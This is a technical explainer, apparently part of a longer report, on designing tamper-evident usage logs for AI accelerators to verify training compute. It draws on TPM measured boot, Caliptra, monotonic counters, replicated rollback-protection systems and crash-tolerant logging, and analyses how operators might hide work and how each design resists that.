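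A blockchain is useful when the parties can't agree on a list of witnesses, or when a verifier might be unable to reach an honest one. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* makes the second argument for a public log of software signatures. A client of that log has to reach at least one honest witness that has seen a conflicting checkpoint, and an attacker who controls the client's network can block the connection. Putting checkpoints on Ethereum gives the client another place to look, although the client then needs a reliable connection to Ethereum. Only the checkpoints have to go on the blockchain, which takes one short entry an hour for a fleet of any size, and the records can stay with the operator.

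## Learning from TPM measured boot

With a hash chain, a verifier can check a log of any length against a few protected bytes, even if the log is on the operator's own disk. The most widely deployed device that works this way is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that is in many servers and nearly all recent PCs and is required by Windows 11. The TPM keeps hashes of the software a computer loads at startup, while the full list of that software stays in ordinary memory or an ordinary file, where the machine's owner can edit it.

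### Recording a boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage records the next one before running it:

1. The current stage hashes the next stage's code to get a measurement.
2. It sends the measurement to the TPM, which adds it to one of its 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs).
3. It appends an event to the log, giving the register number, the measurement and a description.
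4. It starts the next stage.

The TPM adds a measurement by "extending" the register:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

This is the hash chain formula again, except that the TPM holds the latest hash. Software can't set a register to a value of its choice or remove a measurement, but it can reset a few registers. According to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_pcrreset(1)*, an operating system can reset registers 16 and 23, so a log that must resist tampering by the machine's owner should avoid those two.

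strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 events from a real boot of a PC running Ubuntu Linux, spread over registers 0 to 9 and 14. Each SHA-256 register takes up 32 bytes, however many events it records.

To check the machine, a verifier sends a nonce and names the registers it wants to see. The TPM hashes the values in those registers and signs the result together with the nonce. This signed statement is a quote. As the tutorial *TPM2_Quote()* explains, the quote does not contain the register values, so the machine sends them separately and unsigned, along with the event log. The verifier then checks three things:

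- The signature is valid and covers the new nonce.
- The register values give the hash in the quote.
- Replaying the log, by extending an empty register with each event in turn, gives the register values.

If all three hold, the log is genuine, and the verifier can compare each measurement with a list of approved software.

### Replaying three events

The toy hash function from the previous section (add, square, keep the remainder after dividing by 997) works here too. Suppose the firmware's measurement is 215, the boot loader's is 388 and the kernel's is 641. The register starts at 0 and goes to 363, then 696, then 945, which is the only value the TPM keeps.

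| Log the operator hands over | Replayed values | Matches 945? |
|---|---|---|
| All three events | 363, 696, 945 | Yes |
| Boot loader removed | 363, 49 | No |
| Kernel removed | 363, 696 | No |
| Boot loader's 388 replaced by an approved 402 | 363, 983, 311 | No |

The third row is a truncation, which a hash chain alone would not detect. The register exposes it because the operator can't set the register back to 696 while the machine is running.

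The verifier can tell from the replay that the log is wrong, but not what is missing from it. If the operator loses the whole log, the verifier has only the value 945, which any number of events could have produced.

### What carries over to a usage log

A logging unit could extend a protected register with each hourly record and leave the records on the operator's disk. A laptop could replay five years of them in a fraction of a second. If the operator deleted 50 of 1,000 records, the result of the replay would not match the register.

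Unlike a boot log, a usage log keeps growing. At ten kernel runs a second, an itemised log would gain 315 million events a year. To avoid replaying all of them at each check, the verifier would have to keep the last register value it accepted and start from there. The log may also grow between the quote and the operator's copying the file, so the verifier should accept a log if replaying it produces the quoted value at some point, and leave any later events for the next check.

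The bigger problem is that the registers return to their starting values when the power goes off. That suits measured boot, where each start begins a new list. In a usage log, it would let the operator run a chip for 20 days, cut the power for ten seconds, and start again with an empty register and an empty log. At the working rate used earlier, doing this with 10,000 chips would remove 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations from the record, more than two-thirds of the EU threshold.

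The TPM partly addresses this with two counters, which it signs in every quote along with its clock reading. The reset count goes up each time the machine starts from scratch, and it keeps its value when the power is off. The restart count goes up when the machine comes back from sleep or hibernation, and it returns to zero at the next full start. If the reset count was 41 at the last check and is 44 now, the machine has started three times since. A verifier that receives only the current boot's log can tell that it is missing the logs of the two boots in between and the end of the boot it last checked.

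For a usage log, this would let the verifier detect a loss that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the verifier still wouldn't know how much work the chip did in those sessions. The owner of a machine can also reset both counts to zero by clearing its TPM, so a usage log needs a count that the operator can't clear.

Finally, a register reflects what the machine loaded, not what the software did afterwards. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over an approved kernel an hour after it starts, the register doesn't change. Like a GPU's attestation report, the register also doesn't measure how much work the machine did.

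### Measurements after boot

Linux applies the method to a running system through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before the kernel runs a program or opens a file that its policy covers, IMA hashes the file, extends a register (number 10 by default) and adds an entry to a list in the kernel's memory. The first entry is a hash of the boot registers, which ties the list to the preceding boot. If another program has the file open for writing, the hash might not match what the kernel then uses, so IMA also records a violation. A usage log could likewise mark an hour in which the meter failed instead of leaving it out.

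IMA is closer to a usage log than measured boot is, because its list keeps growing until the machine restarts. But it normally measures a program once, and again only if the file changes, so a training program leaves the same entry whether it runs for a minute or a month. An operator can also start a kernel with IMA turned off. The boot log would show which kernel and settings the machine used, so the verifier has to check both logs.

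systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, adds measurements of its own, including a record of which users have logged in since boot. Each user leaves one entry per boot, however long they stay. A TPM has too few registers for all these purposes, so systemd builds extra ones in the TPM's general storage. Two of the difficulties it ran into would also affect a usage log.

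The first is that anyone with access to the TPM can delete one of these extra registers and create it again at zero. To prevent a replay of false events, systemd allows the first write only during an early phase of the boot. It also measures each extra register's identity into an ordinary register, so a replacement with different rules would not match.

The second is wear. The TPM can keep an extra register in its working memory, which is scarce, or in permanent memory, which wears out with repeated writes. systemd uses permanent memory only for a register that it writes once per boot, and working memory for those it expects to write often. Hourly usage records are also written often, but they must survive a power cut.

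systemd also offers a real example of an event that nobody recorded. PC firmware is supposed to measure certain data about the machine's hardware and settings, but systemd's developers found that many machines' firmware does not. They now make the measurement themselves. On the affected machines, the log and the register had agreed perfectly, because the event was missing from both.

### Caliptra's measurement vault

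A TPM on a server's motherboard measures the host computer, not the AI chip. It is also easier to attack, because an operator can intercept signals on the board. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products, puts a similar set of registers inside the chip. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes its specifications, circuit designs and firmware. The project's overview slides, *Caliptra*, list AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as founding companies and GPUs among the target devices.

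The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* revision 2.1, describes a vault of 32 registers of 48 bytes each. The registers hold current measurements, which cover only the firmware running now, and cumulative or "journey" measurements, which cover every version since the last cold boot (a start from full power-off). The distinction matters because data-centre operators often update firmware without restarting the chip.

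Suppose firmware B has a fault that makes it count only half of a chip's operations. One chip goes from version A to B to C, and another goes straight from A to C. Both now run C, so their current measurements are identical, but their journey measurements differ, and a verifier can tell from the log which chip ran B. Caliptra adds B's measurement to the register before B starts, so B can't remove it. The verifier can then use the firmware version in each of that chip's records to find which hours are in doubt.

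CHIPS Alliance leaves the log unprotected, since any change to it would make the replay fail. Caliptra can hold up to eight measurements from other parts of the chip before its main firmware loads. If the chip exceeds that limit, CHIPS Alliance requires attestation to stay off until the next cold reset. A usage log could likewise stop signing when it can't keep up with new entries, so that it never signs an incomplete record.

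### Rebuilding a history from reboot counters

Other components on the chip can restart or update while the rest keeps running. Caliptra keeps a reboot counter for each component and extends its journey measurement at every restart or update. The event log needs entries only for the updates, as in this example from the specification:

| What happens | Reboot counter | Entry in the event log | Added to the journey |
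|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot with firmware A | 0 | 0, A | A |
| Partial reset | 1 | None | A |
| Update to firmware B | 2 | 2, B | B |
| Partial reset | 3 | None | B |
| Partial reset | 4 | None | B |

The verifier receives two log entries and a counter value of 4. It works out that A started at counts 0 and 1, and B at counts 2, 3 and 4. It then extends an empty register with A, A, B, B and B, and compares the result with the signed journey measurement. If the operator hid the update to B, the replay would use A five times and fail. If the operator gave the counter as 3, the replay would have one B too few and also fail.

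This could make an itemised usage log much smaller. For kernels that repeat during training, the log could store one description and a count instead of thousands of identical entries, and the verifier could still rebuild the full chain. This would work only if the repeated entries were exactly the same, so none could include a start time.

The counter may need better protection. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes a quote that returns the 32 register values, the nonce and 32 reset counters, with a signature that covers only the register values and the nonce. If so, an operator who relayed the quote could change a counter without invalidating the signature. The replay would reveal this if every restart also extended the register, but the firmware has separate commands for raising a counter and extending a register. A usage log's signature should also cover the count.

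Caliptra's reboot counters also restart at zero after a cold boot, and all 32 registers are empty. By themselves, the counters and registers can't distinguish a new chip from one that trained models for a year before its operator switched it off. The TPM's reset count would at least show that the power had gone off.

### What Caliptra can't see

Caliptra hashes the measurements that other parts of the chip send it. Its specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat, but that row of its table gives no countermeasure. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review for Microsoft, found a related problem at start-up. At the time, Caliptra relied on another processor on the chip to load Caliptra's firmware and could not reliably measure that processor's own firmware, so that processor was the real root of trust for measurement.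 Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra starts the measurement chain itself.

The review also found a flaw that could have let a hostile chip have a clean firmware image checked but a malicious one loaded. The Caliptra team fixed it before the report came out. In both cases, the register could have held a correct hash of the wrong thing, much as a usage log can hold a valid signature on a false count.

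Caliptra's threat model includes voltage glitches and power analysis, but it excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which are within a state's reach.

### What a usage log would have to add

Caliptra's registers 4 to 30 are available for measurements from other parts of the chip, so a logging unit could use one for its hash chain. The rest of the design would need to go further than either device:

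| Feature | TPM | Caliptra | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| After power-off | Registers reset | Registers reset | Latest hash, sequence number and running total survive |
| Count of restarts | Full starts, until the owner clears it | Component restarts since the last cold boot | All losses of power, with no way to clear the count |
| Source of measurements | Firmware and operating system | Firmware on the chip | A secure meter with a private path |
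| Time of signing | On request | On request | On a fixed schedule, and on request |

Scheduled signing matters because a TPM produces a quote only when someone asks for one. If a verifier checks once a month, the operator can run the chip and cut the power between checks. With hourly signed records, a verifier or an outside party can hold evidence of the work before the power goes off.

The running total should go into protected memory next to the hash, so that it outlasts the records on disk. The hash, sequence number and total come to 52 bytes, slightly more than one Caliptra register, but they have to change with every record and survive every power cut.

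## Protecting the log's state from rollback without on-chip flash

A small microcontroller could keep these 52 bytes of log state in flash, memory that software can rewrite and that holds its contents without power. AI chips generally have no on-chip flash, so the log state is stored in a separate chip that the operator can reach.

### Why an old copy still works

Flash cells need higher voltages and extra manufacturing steps, which the most advanced chip processes don't offer. STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6* explains that the STM32N6 microcontroller, unlike every other product in its family, has no on-chip flash because its 16-nanometre process doesn't support it. Its only permanent memory is 1.5 KB of one-time programmable (OTP) memory, a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. AI chips use even finer processes and have the same limit.

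The STM32N6 stores other data in a flash chip on the board, encrypted with a key based on a 256-bit secret in the STM32N6's fuses. Software can't read the secret, and only the chip that encrypted the data can decrypt it. An operator couldn't read or alter a log state stored this way, but it could copy the encrypted block at record 950 and write it back after record 1,000. The old block would decrypt correctly because the same chip encrypted it with the same key. A sequence number inside the block wouldn't help, since a chip that has just powered up has no other number to compare it with. A monotonic counter would supply that number, but the counter also needs storage that the operator can't roll back.

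### Counting with fuses

The simplest counter is the number of blown fuses. Each increment blows one more, the count can't go down, and nothing leaves the chip. But the STM32N6 has only 1.5 KB of fuses, or 12,288 bits, which would last 33 years at one increment a day or 512 days at one an hour. Five years of hourly records would need 43,800 fuses, about 3.6 times the entire memory. Fewer than 12,288 are available for counting, because the chip already uses some for keys, a password and its life-cycle state. O'Gara and colleagues also consider fuse counting practical only for rare events, such as licence activations.

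Counting days instead of hours would stretch the supply, but it would leave the same 23-hour gap as daily anchors.

A better use is to burn one fuse per restart. The logging unit reloads its state only when it powers up, so every rollback needs a restart. If each checkpoint included the restart count, the verifier would know how many opportunities the operator had to roll back the state, but not whether it used them. The unit would have to stop signing when the fuses ran out. Otherwise an operator could restart the chip once a minute, use up all 12,288 fuses in eight and a half days, and then roll back the state without any further restarts being counted.

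### A counter in the flash chip

The board already needs a flash chip to hold firmware. Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification* (2013) adds a replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC) to the kind of flash chip found on PC motherboards. The specification's threat model is an attacker who can record and replay the signals between the chips, change data in transit, or unsolder the flash chip and replace it. The operator of an AI chip can do all of these.

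The flash chip has at least four 32-bit counters. Each has a secret root key that the factory writes once and nobody can read out. The logging unit holds the same key. Suppose the counter is at 950 and the unit is about to save record 951.

1. At power-up, the unit sends four bytes of new data with a MAC. Both sides combine the data with the root key to get a session key, and the flash chip uses that key to check the MAC.
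2. To raise the counter, the unit sends an increment command that contains the current value, 950, and a MAC.
3. The flash chip checks the MAC and confirms that its counter does stand at 950. It then stores 951.
4. The unit reads a status byte that reports success. This byte has no MAC, so a device that the operator had wired in between the chips could have blocked the increment and sent the byte itself.
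5. The unit therefore sends a read request with a new 12-byte nonce and a MAC.
6. The flash chip returns the nonce and the value 951, with a MAC over both. If everything matches, the unit knows that the counter has moved.

The operator gains nothing by replaying recorded messages. An old increment command contains the value 950 and fails once the counter stands at 951, and an old reply contains the wrong nonce. Delaying an increment command doesn't help either, because it can still only raise the counter. An outside verifier can't rely on the reply, because anyone with the shared key could have made it, so the logging unit has to check the reply and then sign the value with its own private key.

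Flash wears out, and Intel assumes a limit of 100,000 erasures. A counter that erased its memory at every increment would last 11.4 years if it were incremented once an hour. But flash can change single bits in one direction without an erasure, and needs one only to change them back. If each increment changes one bit, a 4 KB block can count 32,768 increments per erasure, or about 3.3 billion before it wears out.

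Update speed varies more between flash chips. Each chip has a declared minimum interval between updates, on a scale that starts at 5 seconds and doubles at each step, up to about 45 hours. An hourly log needs a chip rated at 43 minutes or less.

Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) moves the counters into the embedded controller, a small processor that manages basic functions on a PC's motherboard. It allows up to 256 counters and recommends that each command take at most 50 milliseconds. The controller's firmware carries out the commands, so a verifier would have to trust that firmware as well as the AI chip's own.

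### Swapping the flash chip

An operator could also replace the flash chip with a new one. The new chip doesn't have the root key, so its replies fail the MAC check. But if the logging unit then pairs with any blank chip it finds, the operator gets a counter at zero and can start the log again.

The unit could refuse to pair a second time, but flash chips fail, and in a fleet of 100,000 some honest operators would lose the use of an expensive accelerator. As a compromise, the unit could require the verifier's signed permission for each new pairing and blow a fuse each time. Replacements are rare enough that a limited supply of fuses would suffice, and each checkpoint could include the number of pairings so far.

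The root key is also most exposed during pairing, because the command that writes it sends it unencrypted and anyone probing the wires can copy it. An operator with the key could program a blank part, raise its counter from 0 to 950 and restore the log state from record 950. At one increment every five seconds, raising the counter would take 79 minutes. The first pairing therefore has to take place in a factory that the verifier trusts, and an inspector has to watch any later ones.

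This design also requires trusting the flash maker. Intel allows a manufacturing test mode that erases the root key without revealing it, and lets each maker decide whether the counter then keeps its value or resets. An erased part would no longer work with the old key, but someone who had copied the key could write it back. A laboratory that could open a flash chip and read the key wouldn't need the test mode.

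### Other places on the board

Some boards use eMMC, a storage chip common in phones that combines flash with its own controller. It includes a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), which accepts a write only with a valid MAC and the current write count. Unlike an RPMC, the RPMB can hold data as well as a number, so it could store all 52 bytes of the log state.

According to Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, a guide for small trusted programs on PCs, a counter's protection depends on the storage behind it. On machines that boot from eMMC, the RPMB protects the counter with or without a coin battery. On machines that boot from ordinary serial flash, the protection needs the battery, and clearing the motherboard's settings resets the counter to zero. To limit wear, Intel also allows each program only 100 increments until the machine restarts or the counter goes 24 hours without a change. A log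 that increments the counter hourly would reach this limit in about four days, and would then need a restart or a day's pause.

A TPM also has protected memory and counters, as does a secure element, the kind of tamper-resistant chip used in bank cards. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) quotes earlier measurements of 97 milliseconds per TPM increment and a lifetime of 0.3 to 1.4 million writes. Its own speed comparison implies about 12 milliseconds, so TPMs differ widely in speed. At one write an hour, 0.3 million writes would last 34 years, but at one a minute they would last about seven months. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) kept the latest hash of a program's history in a TPM and used a backup power supply to reduce the number of writes.

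Intel once offered counters for SGX programs as well. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) reports that removing the motherboard's battery or reinstalling the trusted software often reset such counters, and Intel has since withdrawn the service.

The last local option is ordinary memory with a battery. The STM32N6 has a small block of memory that a coin cell can keep powered, along with tamper sensors that work while the rest of the chip is off. One sensor sends a changing signal out through one pin and checks that it returns through another. If someone cuts the wire between the pins, the chip can erase the memory at once, so that the attack destroys the log's state but doesn't restore an old one.

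A flat battery has the same effect, so the logging unit must not treat blank memory as proof that the chip is new. A single fuse, blown when the log begins, is enough to distinguish a used chip from a new one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using layers of batteries. Small batteries inside a sealed enclosure would trigger a response if someone removed the larger ones outside for longer than maintenance takes.

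The table compares these options for an hourly log. It also includes counters on other machines, which need no special hardware on the board.

| Where the count is | Lifetime at one update an hour | Speed | What the operator could attack | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTP fuses | 512 days at most | Under a second | Only the AI chip itself | Nothing |
| RPMC in flash | Longer than the chip's | One update per 5 seconds at best | Flash chip, its wires and the pairing | A flash chip with these commands |
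| RPMB in eMMC | Depends on flash wear | Under Intel's limit, 100 updates before a restart or a day's pause | Storage chip, its wires and the pairing | An eMMC chip |
| TPM or secure element | 34 to 160 years, on the TPM figures | 12 to 250 milliseconds | Security chip, its wires and the pairing | A separate security chip |
| Battery-backed memory | Until the battery fails | As fast as ordinary memory | Battery and tamper sensors | A battery and an enclosure |
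| Other machines | No wear limit | 3 to 40 milliseconds | Network, and the machines' power | Several servers |

For hourly records on a board with no battery, the RPMC looks like the best local option, provided that someone trustworthy supervises the pairing. It lasts long enough and uses a part the board needs anyway.

### Putting the counter value in every checkpoint

The logging unit can detect a rollback by comparing its saved state with the counter. If it also includes the counter value in every signed checkpoint, the verifier can make the comparison too. Suppose the counter goes up once per record, so it normally equals the log's length, and the operator restarts the chip at record 1,000. The unit resumes from whichever saved state it receives.

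| What the operator does | Length in next checkpoint | Counter in next checkpoint | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the current state | 1,001 | 1,001 | Nothing is missing |
| Supplies the state from record 950 | 951 | 1,001 | 50 records are missing |
| Later goes back to the state from record 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,002 | One record belongs to another branch |
| Supplies the state from record 950 and a cloned flash chip set to 950 | 951 | 951 | Nothing, without an earlier checkpoint beyond 950 |

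The difference between the two numbers never shrinks along any one branch of the log, so the branch's latest checkpoint shows how many records it lacks. The counter value also defeats the trick with daily anchors. If an operator ran the chip for 23 hours, restored the morning's state and wrote a single record, the length in the next checkpoint would have risen by 1 and the counter by 24.

The third row covers forks. The operator can create two branches from one saved state, but each new record on either branch uses up a value from the same counter. At most one branch can therefore be free of gaps, and anyone who receives the other can see that records are missing without consulting anyone else. If the counter is cloned, this protection is lost, and only an outside checkpoint can expose the fork.

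### Two saved states with the same number

A counter can fail even when nobody has cloned it. Niu and colleagues point out that a counter value doesn't identify one particular saved state. Suppose the logging unit saves its state first and raises the counter afterwards, starting from 950:

1. The chip idles for an hour. The unit saves state A, marked 951, and the operator cuts the power before the increment.
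2. The counter still stands at 950, so after the restart the operator can supply the state marked 950. The chip works at full speed for an hour. The unit saves state B, also marked 951, and raises the counter to 951.
3. The operator restarts the chip and supplies state A. The numbers match, so the unit accepts it, and the hour of work has disappeared.

By repeating this, an operator could hide every second hour. The length and counter would agree in every checkpoint.

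One remedy is to raise the counter before each save, so that no two saved states share a number. But if the power fails between the two steps, an untampered chip will look as if someone had rolled it back. The other remedy is to protect the state's hash instead of a number, since only one state can match the hash. An RPMC can't do this because it stores only a count, but an RPMB, a TPM or battery-backed memory can.

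### Counters on other machines

A chip with no protected storage could store its latest count or hash on other machines. Researchers developed this approach for cloud programs, which may need thousands of updates a second and would soon wear out a hardware counter.

ROTE, published in 2017, uses a group of trusted programs on separate machines. To raise its counter, a program sends the new value to a set of the others, then reads the value back from the same set to confirm that they stored it. An administrator has to set up the group. Niu and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit ROTE's restart procedure to create two groups running at the same time, which makes both rollbacks and forks possible. Keshavarzi and colleagues call ROTE safe, but they describe only the write and read rounds, not the restart procedure. They object that ROTE can stall because the same set of machines may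 not be available for both rounds.

Narrator replaces the administrator with a blockchain, which it uses only during setup. Each machine registers on the blockchain once, so a second group on the same machines would find the earlier entries and stop. Using it for every update would be far too expensive. At the average Bitcoin fee of $1.60 that Niu and colleagues quote, hourly updates from 100,000 chips would cost $160,000 an hour.

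After setup, Narrator can lose just under half of its machines and keep working. Before a program acts on a request, it saves its current state and the request to disk and sends their hash to the machines. It acts only after a majority of them confirm the hash. After a restart, the program asks the machines for the latest hash and accepts only a saved state that matches.

Nimble's trusted components are small programs called endorsers. Each runs in a TEE, holds the length and latest hash of each log in working memory, and has no command to revert a log to an earlier state. Ordinary cloud storage holds the logs themselves. To read the latest entry, a client sends a nonce, and a majority of the endorsers must sign it together with the latest hash. Angel and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the core design is safe.

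| System | Updates a second | Time per update | Time for 100,000 chips to update at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE, as Niu and colleagues measured it | About 200 | About 5 milliseconds, from its rate | 8 minutes |
| Narrator, five machines | About 6,000 | 3 to 8 milliseconds | 17 seconds |
| Nimble, records in working memory | About 50,000 | Under 3.2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Nimble, records in Azure cloud storage | About 2,600 | Usually 30 to 40 milliseconds | 38 seconds |

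The tests used different hardware, so small differences between their results mean little. The fastest Nimble figure also comes from a store that would lose its data in a crash. All of these systems are fast enough for a usage log, since 100,000 chips produce only 28 records a second. Distance doesn't rule them out either, since Narrator's two rounds of messages take a little over 40 milliseconds between sites with a 20-millisecond round trip.

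### When the other machines restart

These systems keep the latest values in working memory, so a machine that restarts has to learn them again from the others. The obvious method is to ask a majority and take the highest value, but this can cause a rollback even if every machine follows the rules. Keshavarzi and colleagues give an example that carries over to a usage log. A chip raises its count from 950 to 951 and sends the new value to machines A, B and C:

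1. C receives 951 and confirms it. It then crashes, restarts, and asks A and B for the latest value. The message hasn't reached either of them yet, so C goes back to 950.
2. B receives 951 and confirms it. The chip now has confirmations from two of three machines and carries on.
3. The chip restarts and asks A and C. Both answer 950.

Their system, TEE-Rex, prevents this by giving each machine a restart number, which the other machines store. When C recovers, it sends B its new number. B's later confirmation includes that number, so the chip detects that C has restarted since C's own confirmation and requests a new one. Earlier designs with restart numbers needed a hardware counter in each machine to keep those numbers from rolling back, but TEE-Rex needs neither a hardware counter nor permanent storage. Nimble avoids the problem by treating a restarted endorser as a new one. The old group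 signs its final state and erases its keys before the new group takes over. This handover took 0.8 seconds for 100,000 logs.

TEE-Rex never returns an old value as a new one, however many machines lose their memory, but it may stop answering if too many restart close together. It needs more machines than the number that may fail permanently plus the number that may crash at least once. For example, if one machine may fail permanently and three may crash at least once, it needs five. Keshavarzi and colleagues prove that no design can work with fewer under the same conditions.

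### When the operator owns every machine

All of these designs assume that the TEEs remain secure. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and note that current TEEs can't withstand someone with access to the hardware. This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator. But if the peers that store an AI chip's count are other machines in the same building, perhaps the logging units of neighbouring chips, the operator has physical access to all of them.

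The operator would not need to compromise many machines. With five machines and a simple majority, a chip might store its count on A, B and C. After a restart, the operator can block messages so that only C, D and E answer. D and E never received the latest count, so if the operator has compromised C, the chip gets an old value. A simple majority of witnesses has the same weakness.

The operator can also switch off the whole building without tampering with the TEEs. Every machine then loses its memory, and no peer still holds the state the others need to recover. The system can either stay down, in which case an ordinary power failure would end every chip's log, or restart from copies on disk, which the operator supplies. The operator could also start a new group of peers and connect the chips to it. Narrator's registration step is meant to block this, but Niu and colleagues left it out of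 their prototype.

Enough of the peers therefore have to be outside the operator's control. For example, the operator could run one of four machines, while a regulator, a treaty partner and an auditing firm ran the other three. If three confirmations were required, the operator couldn't roll back a chip's count, and the log would keep working with one machine offline.

A chip can't resume its log until it reaches the outside machines, so a network fault or an uncooperative partner could hold up a data centre. Requiring the outside machines only at restarts would limit the disruption. The flash chip would increment its counter every hour, and the outside machines would store the count from each hourly checkpoint. An operator who had cloned the flash chip would then also need two of the three outside machines to return the same outdated count.

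## Keeping records correct through power cuts

A computer that loses power usually loses any data it hasn't saved yet. A usage log therefore stops a little early after an accidental power failure, and it looks the same if the operator cut the power to get rid of the last hour of records. The verifier can't treat every such gap as cheating without accusing honest operators, but excusing every gap would let operators hide work by cutting the power.

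### Charging for work before the chip does it

If a logging unit saves its running total only once an hour, the operator can use the trick mentioned earlier and cut the power at minute 59 of each hour. If the power comes back a minute later each time, the log shows no use for a chip that works 23.6 hours a day. A fleet of 10,000 chips could pass the EU threshold unrecorded in 30 days. In practice, each restart would take several minutes and the training program would have to reload its model, but a developer just above a threshold might accept the lost time.

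With charging ahead, the unit adds an allowance of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, an hour's work at the usual rate, to the saved total before the chip does that work. The chip can't continue past the allowance until the unit has saved the next one. After a power cut, the unit resumes from the saved total, which already includes the whole allowance. If the power is cut 59 minutes into each of 24 allowances, the log shows 24 hours of use for 23.6 hours of work. An accidental crash comes at a random point in an allowance, so the log overstates use by an average of half an hour per crash.

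O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest rounding the count up by a set amount at every startup. That amount would have to cover the most work the chip could have done since the last save.

Accidental crashes are too rare to distort a large fleet's total much. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had cut the power to a single eight-GPU server, charging ahead would have added about 1,900 chip-hours to a total of up to 20.7 million, or 0.01 per cent. The excess would have been 18 per cent if each interruption had cut the power to all 16,000 GPUs. Smaller allowances would reduce the excess but would require more frequent writes.

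The error always overstates usage. That suits a regulator, but a cloud company could restart its chips to inflate a customer's bill. Each record can therefore give two figures: the work the chip certainly did, and the unused or unknown part of any allowance that a power cut interrupted. The regulator counts both, and the customer pays only for the first.

### A counter that skips ahead

If the unit adds only whole allowances, a monotonic counter can hold the running total by itself. A count of 1,000 means 1.44 × 10²¹ operations. Because no total is saved separately, the operator can't replace it with an older one.

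Microchip's *Counter Command* describes a suitable counter in a small security chip. The counter never loses a count, even if the power fails during an increment, but some power failures make it go up by more than one. For example, an interrupted step from 950 to 951 might leave it at 952. Overcounting is the better error for a usage log because the operator can't gain from it, but a verifier who compares the counter with the log's length has to allow for a small gap after a power cut.

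The counter stops at 10,000, which is enough for 417 days of continuous work at one hour per count. Lasting five years would require allowances of about 4.4 hours, and an accidental crash would then lose 2.2 hours on average. The chip's buyer can also tie a MAC key to the counter so that the key stops working when the counter reaches its maximum. A logging unit that depended on such a key would stop when its counter ran out, so the operator couldn't use up the counts and then work unrecorded.

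### A capacitor for the last write

A capacitor can power the logging unit for a moment after the supply fails. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter in fast memory that the chip copies to flash as soon as it detects a power failure, with regular saves (perhaps hourly) as a backup. If the unit and its flash draw 0.2 watts and the write takes 10 milliseconds, they use 2 millijoules, which a 250-microfarad capacitor can supply as its voltage falls from 5 to 3 volts. The flash needs an area that is already erased, because erasing one after the power fails could take too long.

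The operator can remove the capacitor, though, and then the minute-59 trick works again. Combining the capacitor with charging ahead is safer. The last write then records how much of the allowance the chip had used, and the unit credits the rest at the next start. If the last write is missing, the whole allowance counts as used, so removing the capacitor only raises the operator's recorded total.

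Each last write must be valid for only one restart. Otherwise, the operator could shut the chip down early in an allowance and keep a copy of that last write. The operator could then restart the chip, let it continue working, cut the power with the capacitor removed, and supply the old copy. To prevent this, the unit raises its counter at every start, before any work, and accepts only a last write that contains the counter's latest value.

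### Two copies of the log state

A power cut can also damage the log state. In *Secure Logging*, Avizheh (2020) breaks an update into three steps: compute the new value, store it, and delete the old one. An operating system may delete the old value before the new one has reached the disk. If the power fails between those two events, both values are lost.

The usual remedy is to keep two copies of the state, each with a number and a MAC. The unit writes the new state over the older copy, reads it back to check it, and leaves the other copy alone until the next update. After a crash, it uses the valid copy with the higher number. At least one copy is always complete, but this doesn't recover work the unit had not yet saved.

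The table compares the methods for a chip that does 23.6 hours of work in a day with a power cut at minute 59 of every hour.

| Method | Order of writes | Use the log shows | How the operator could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly save | Work, then save | None | Cut the power before each save |
| Two copies | Work, save over the older copy, then switch to it | None | Cut the power before each save |
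| Capacitor | Work, then save as the power fails | 23.6 hours | Remove the capacitor |
| Charging ahead | Save, then work | 24 hours | Only by defeating the counter |
| Charging ahead with a capacitor | Save, work, then credit the unused part | 23.6 hours, or 24 without the capacitor | Only by defeating the counter |

A logging unit could use all three. It would raise the counter, write the new state over the older copy, let the chip work, and credit the unused part if the power failed. A crash between the first two steps would leave the state one number behind the counter, but the total would be safe.

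### Crash attacks and expendable records

Charging usage in advance protects the usage total, but not records of single events, such as a firmware change, or the entries in an itemised log. For these, the verifier has to decide which missing records could have been lost in a crash.

*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that existing secure logs were vulnerable to a "crash attack". Many of these logs protect each record with a MAC and then replace the key. If an attacker deletes the last 50 of 1,000 records, the key left on the machine is still the one from record 1,000, so the verifier can detect the mismatch. But an accidental crash can interrupt a key update and destroy the key. The attacker therefore deletes the key too and crashes the machine, which leaves the verifier with what an accidental crash at record 950 could have left.

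To limit this excuse, Blass and Noubir estimate how many records a normal crash can lose, which they call the cache size, *cs*. If the last record the verifier receives is number *n*, the expendable records run from *n* − *cs* + 1 to *n* + *cs*. For example, if the last record is number 11 and the cache size is 4, records 8 to 15 are expendable. A crash could have damaged records 8 to 11 or prevented 12 to 15 from reaching the disk, but if record 5 is missing, somebody has tampered with the log.

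The range of expendable records depends heavily on how often the machine saves. Ahmad and colleagues note that existing audit systems may protect log entries only after tens of seconds. An itemised log with ten entries a second and a 30-second delay has a cache size of 300. A unit that saves every hourly record before it starts the next has a cache size of 1, so only the last record and the one after it are expendable.

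However, the verifier counts back from the last record it receives. The rule alone can't detect the removal of the newest 50.

### SLiC and an operator who watches

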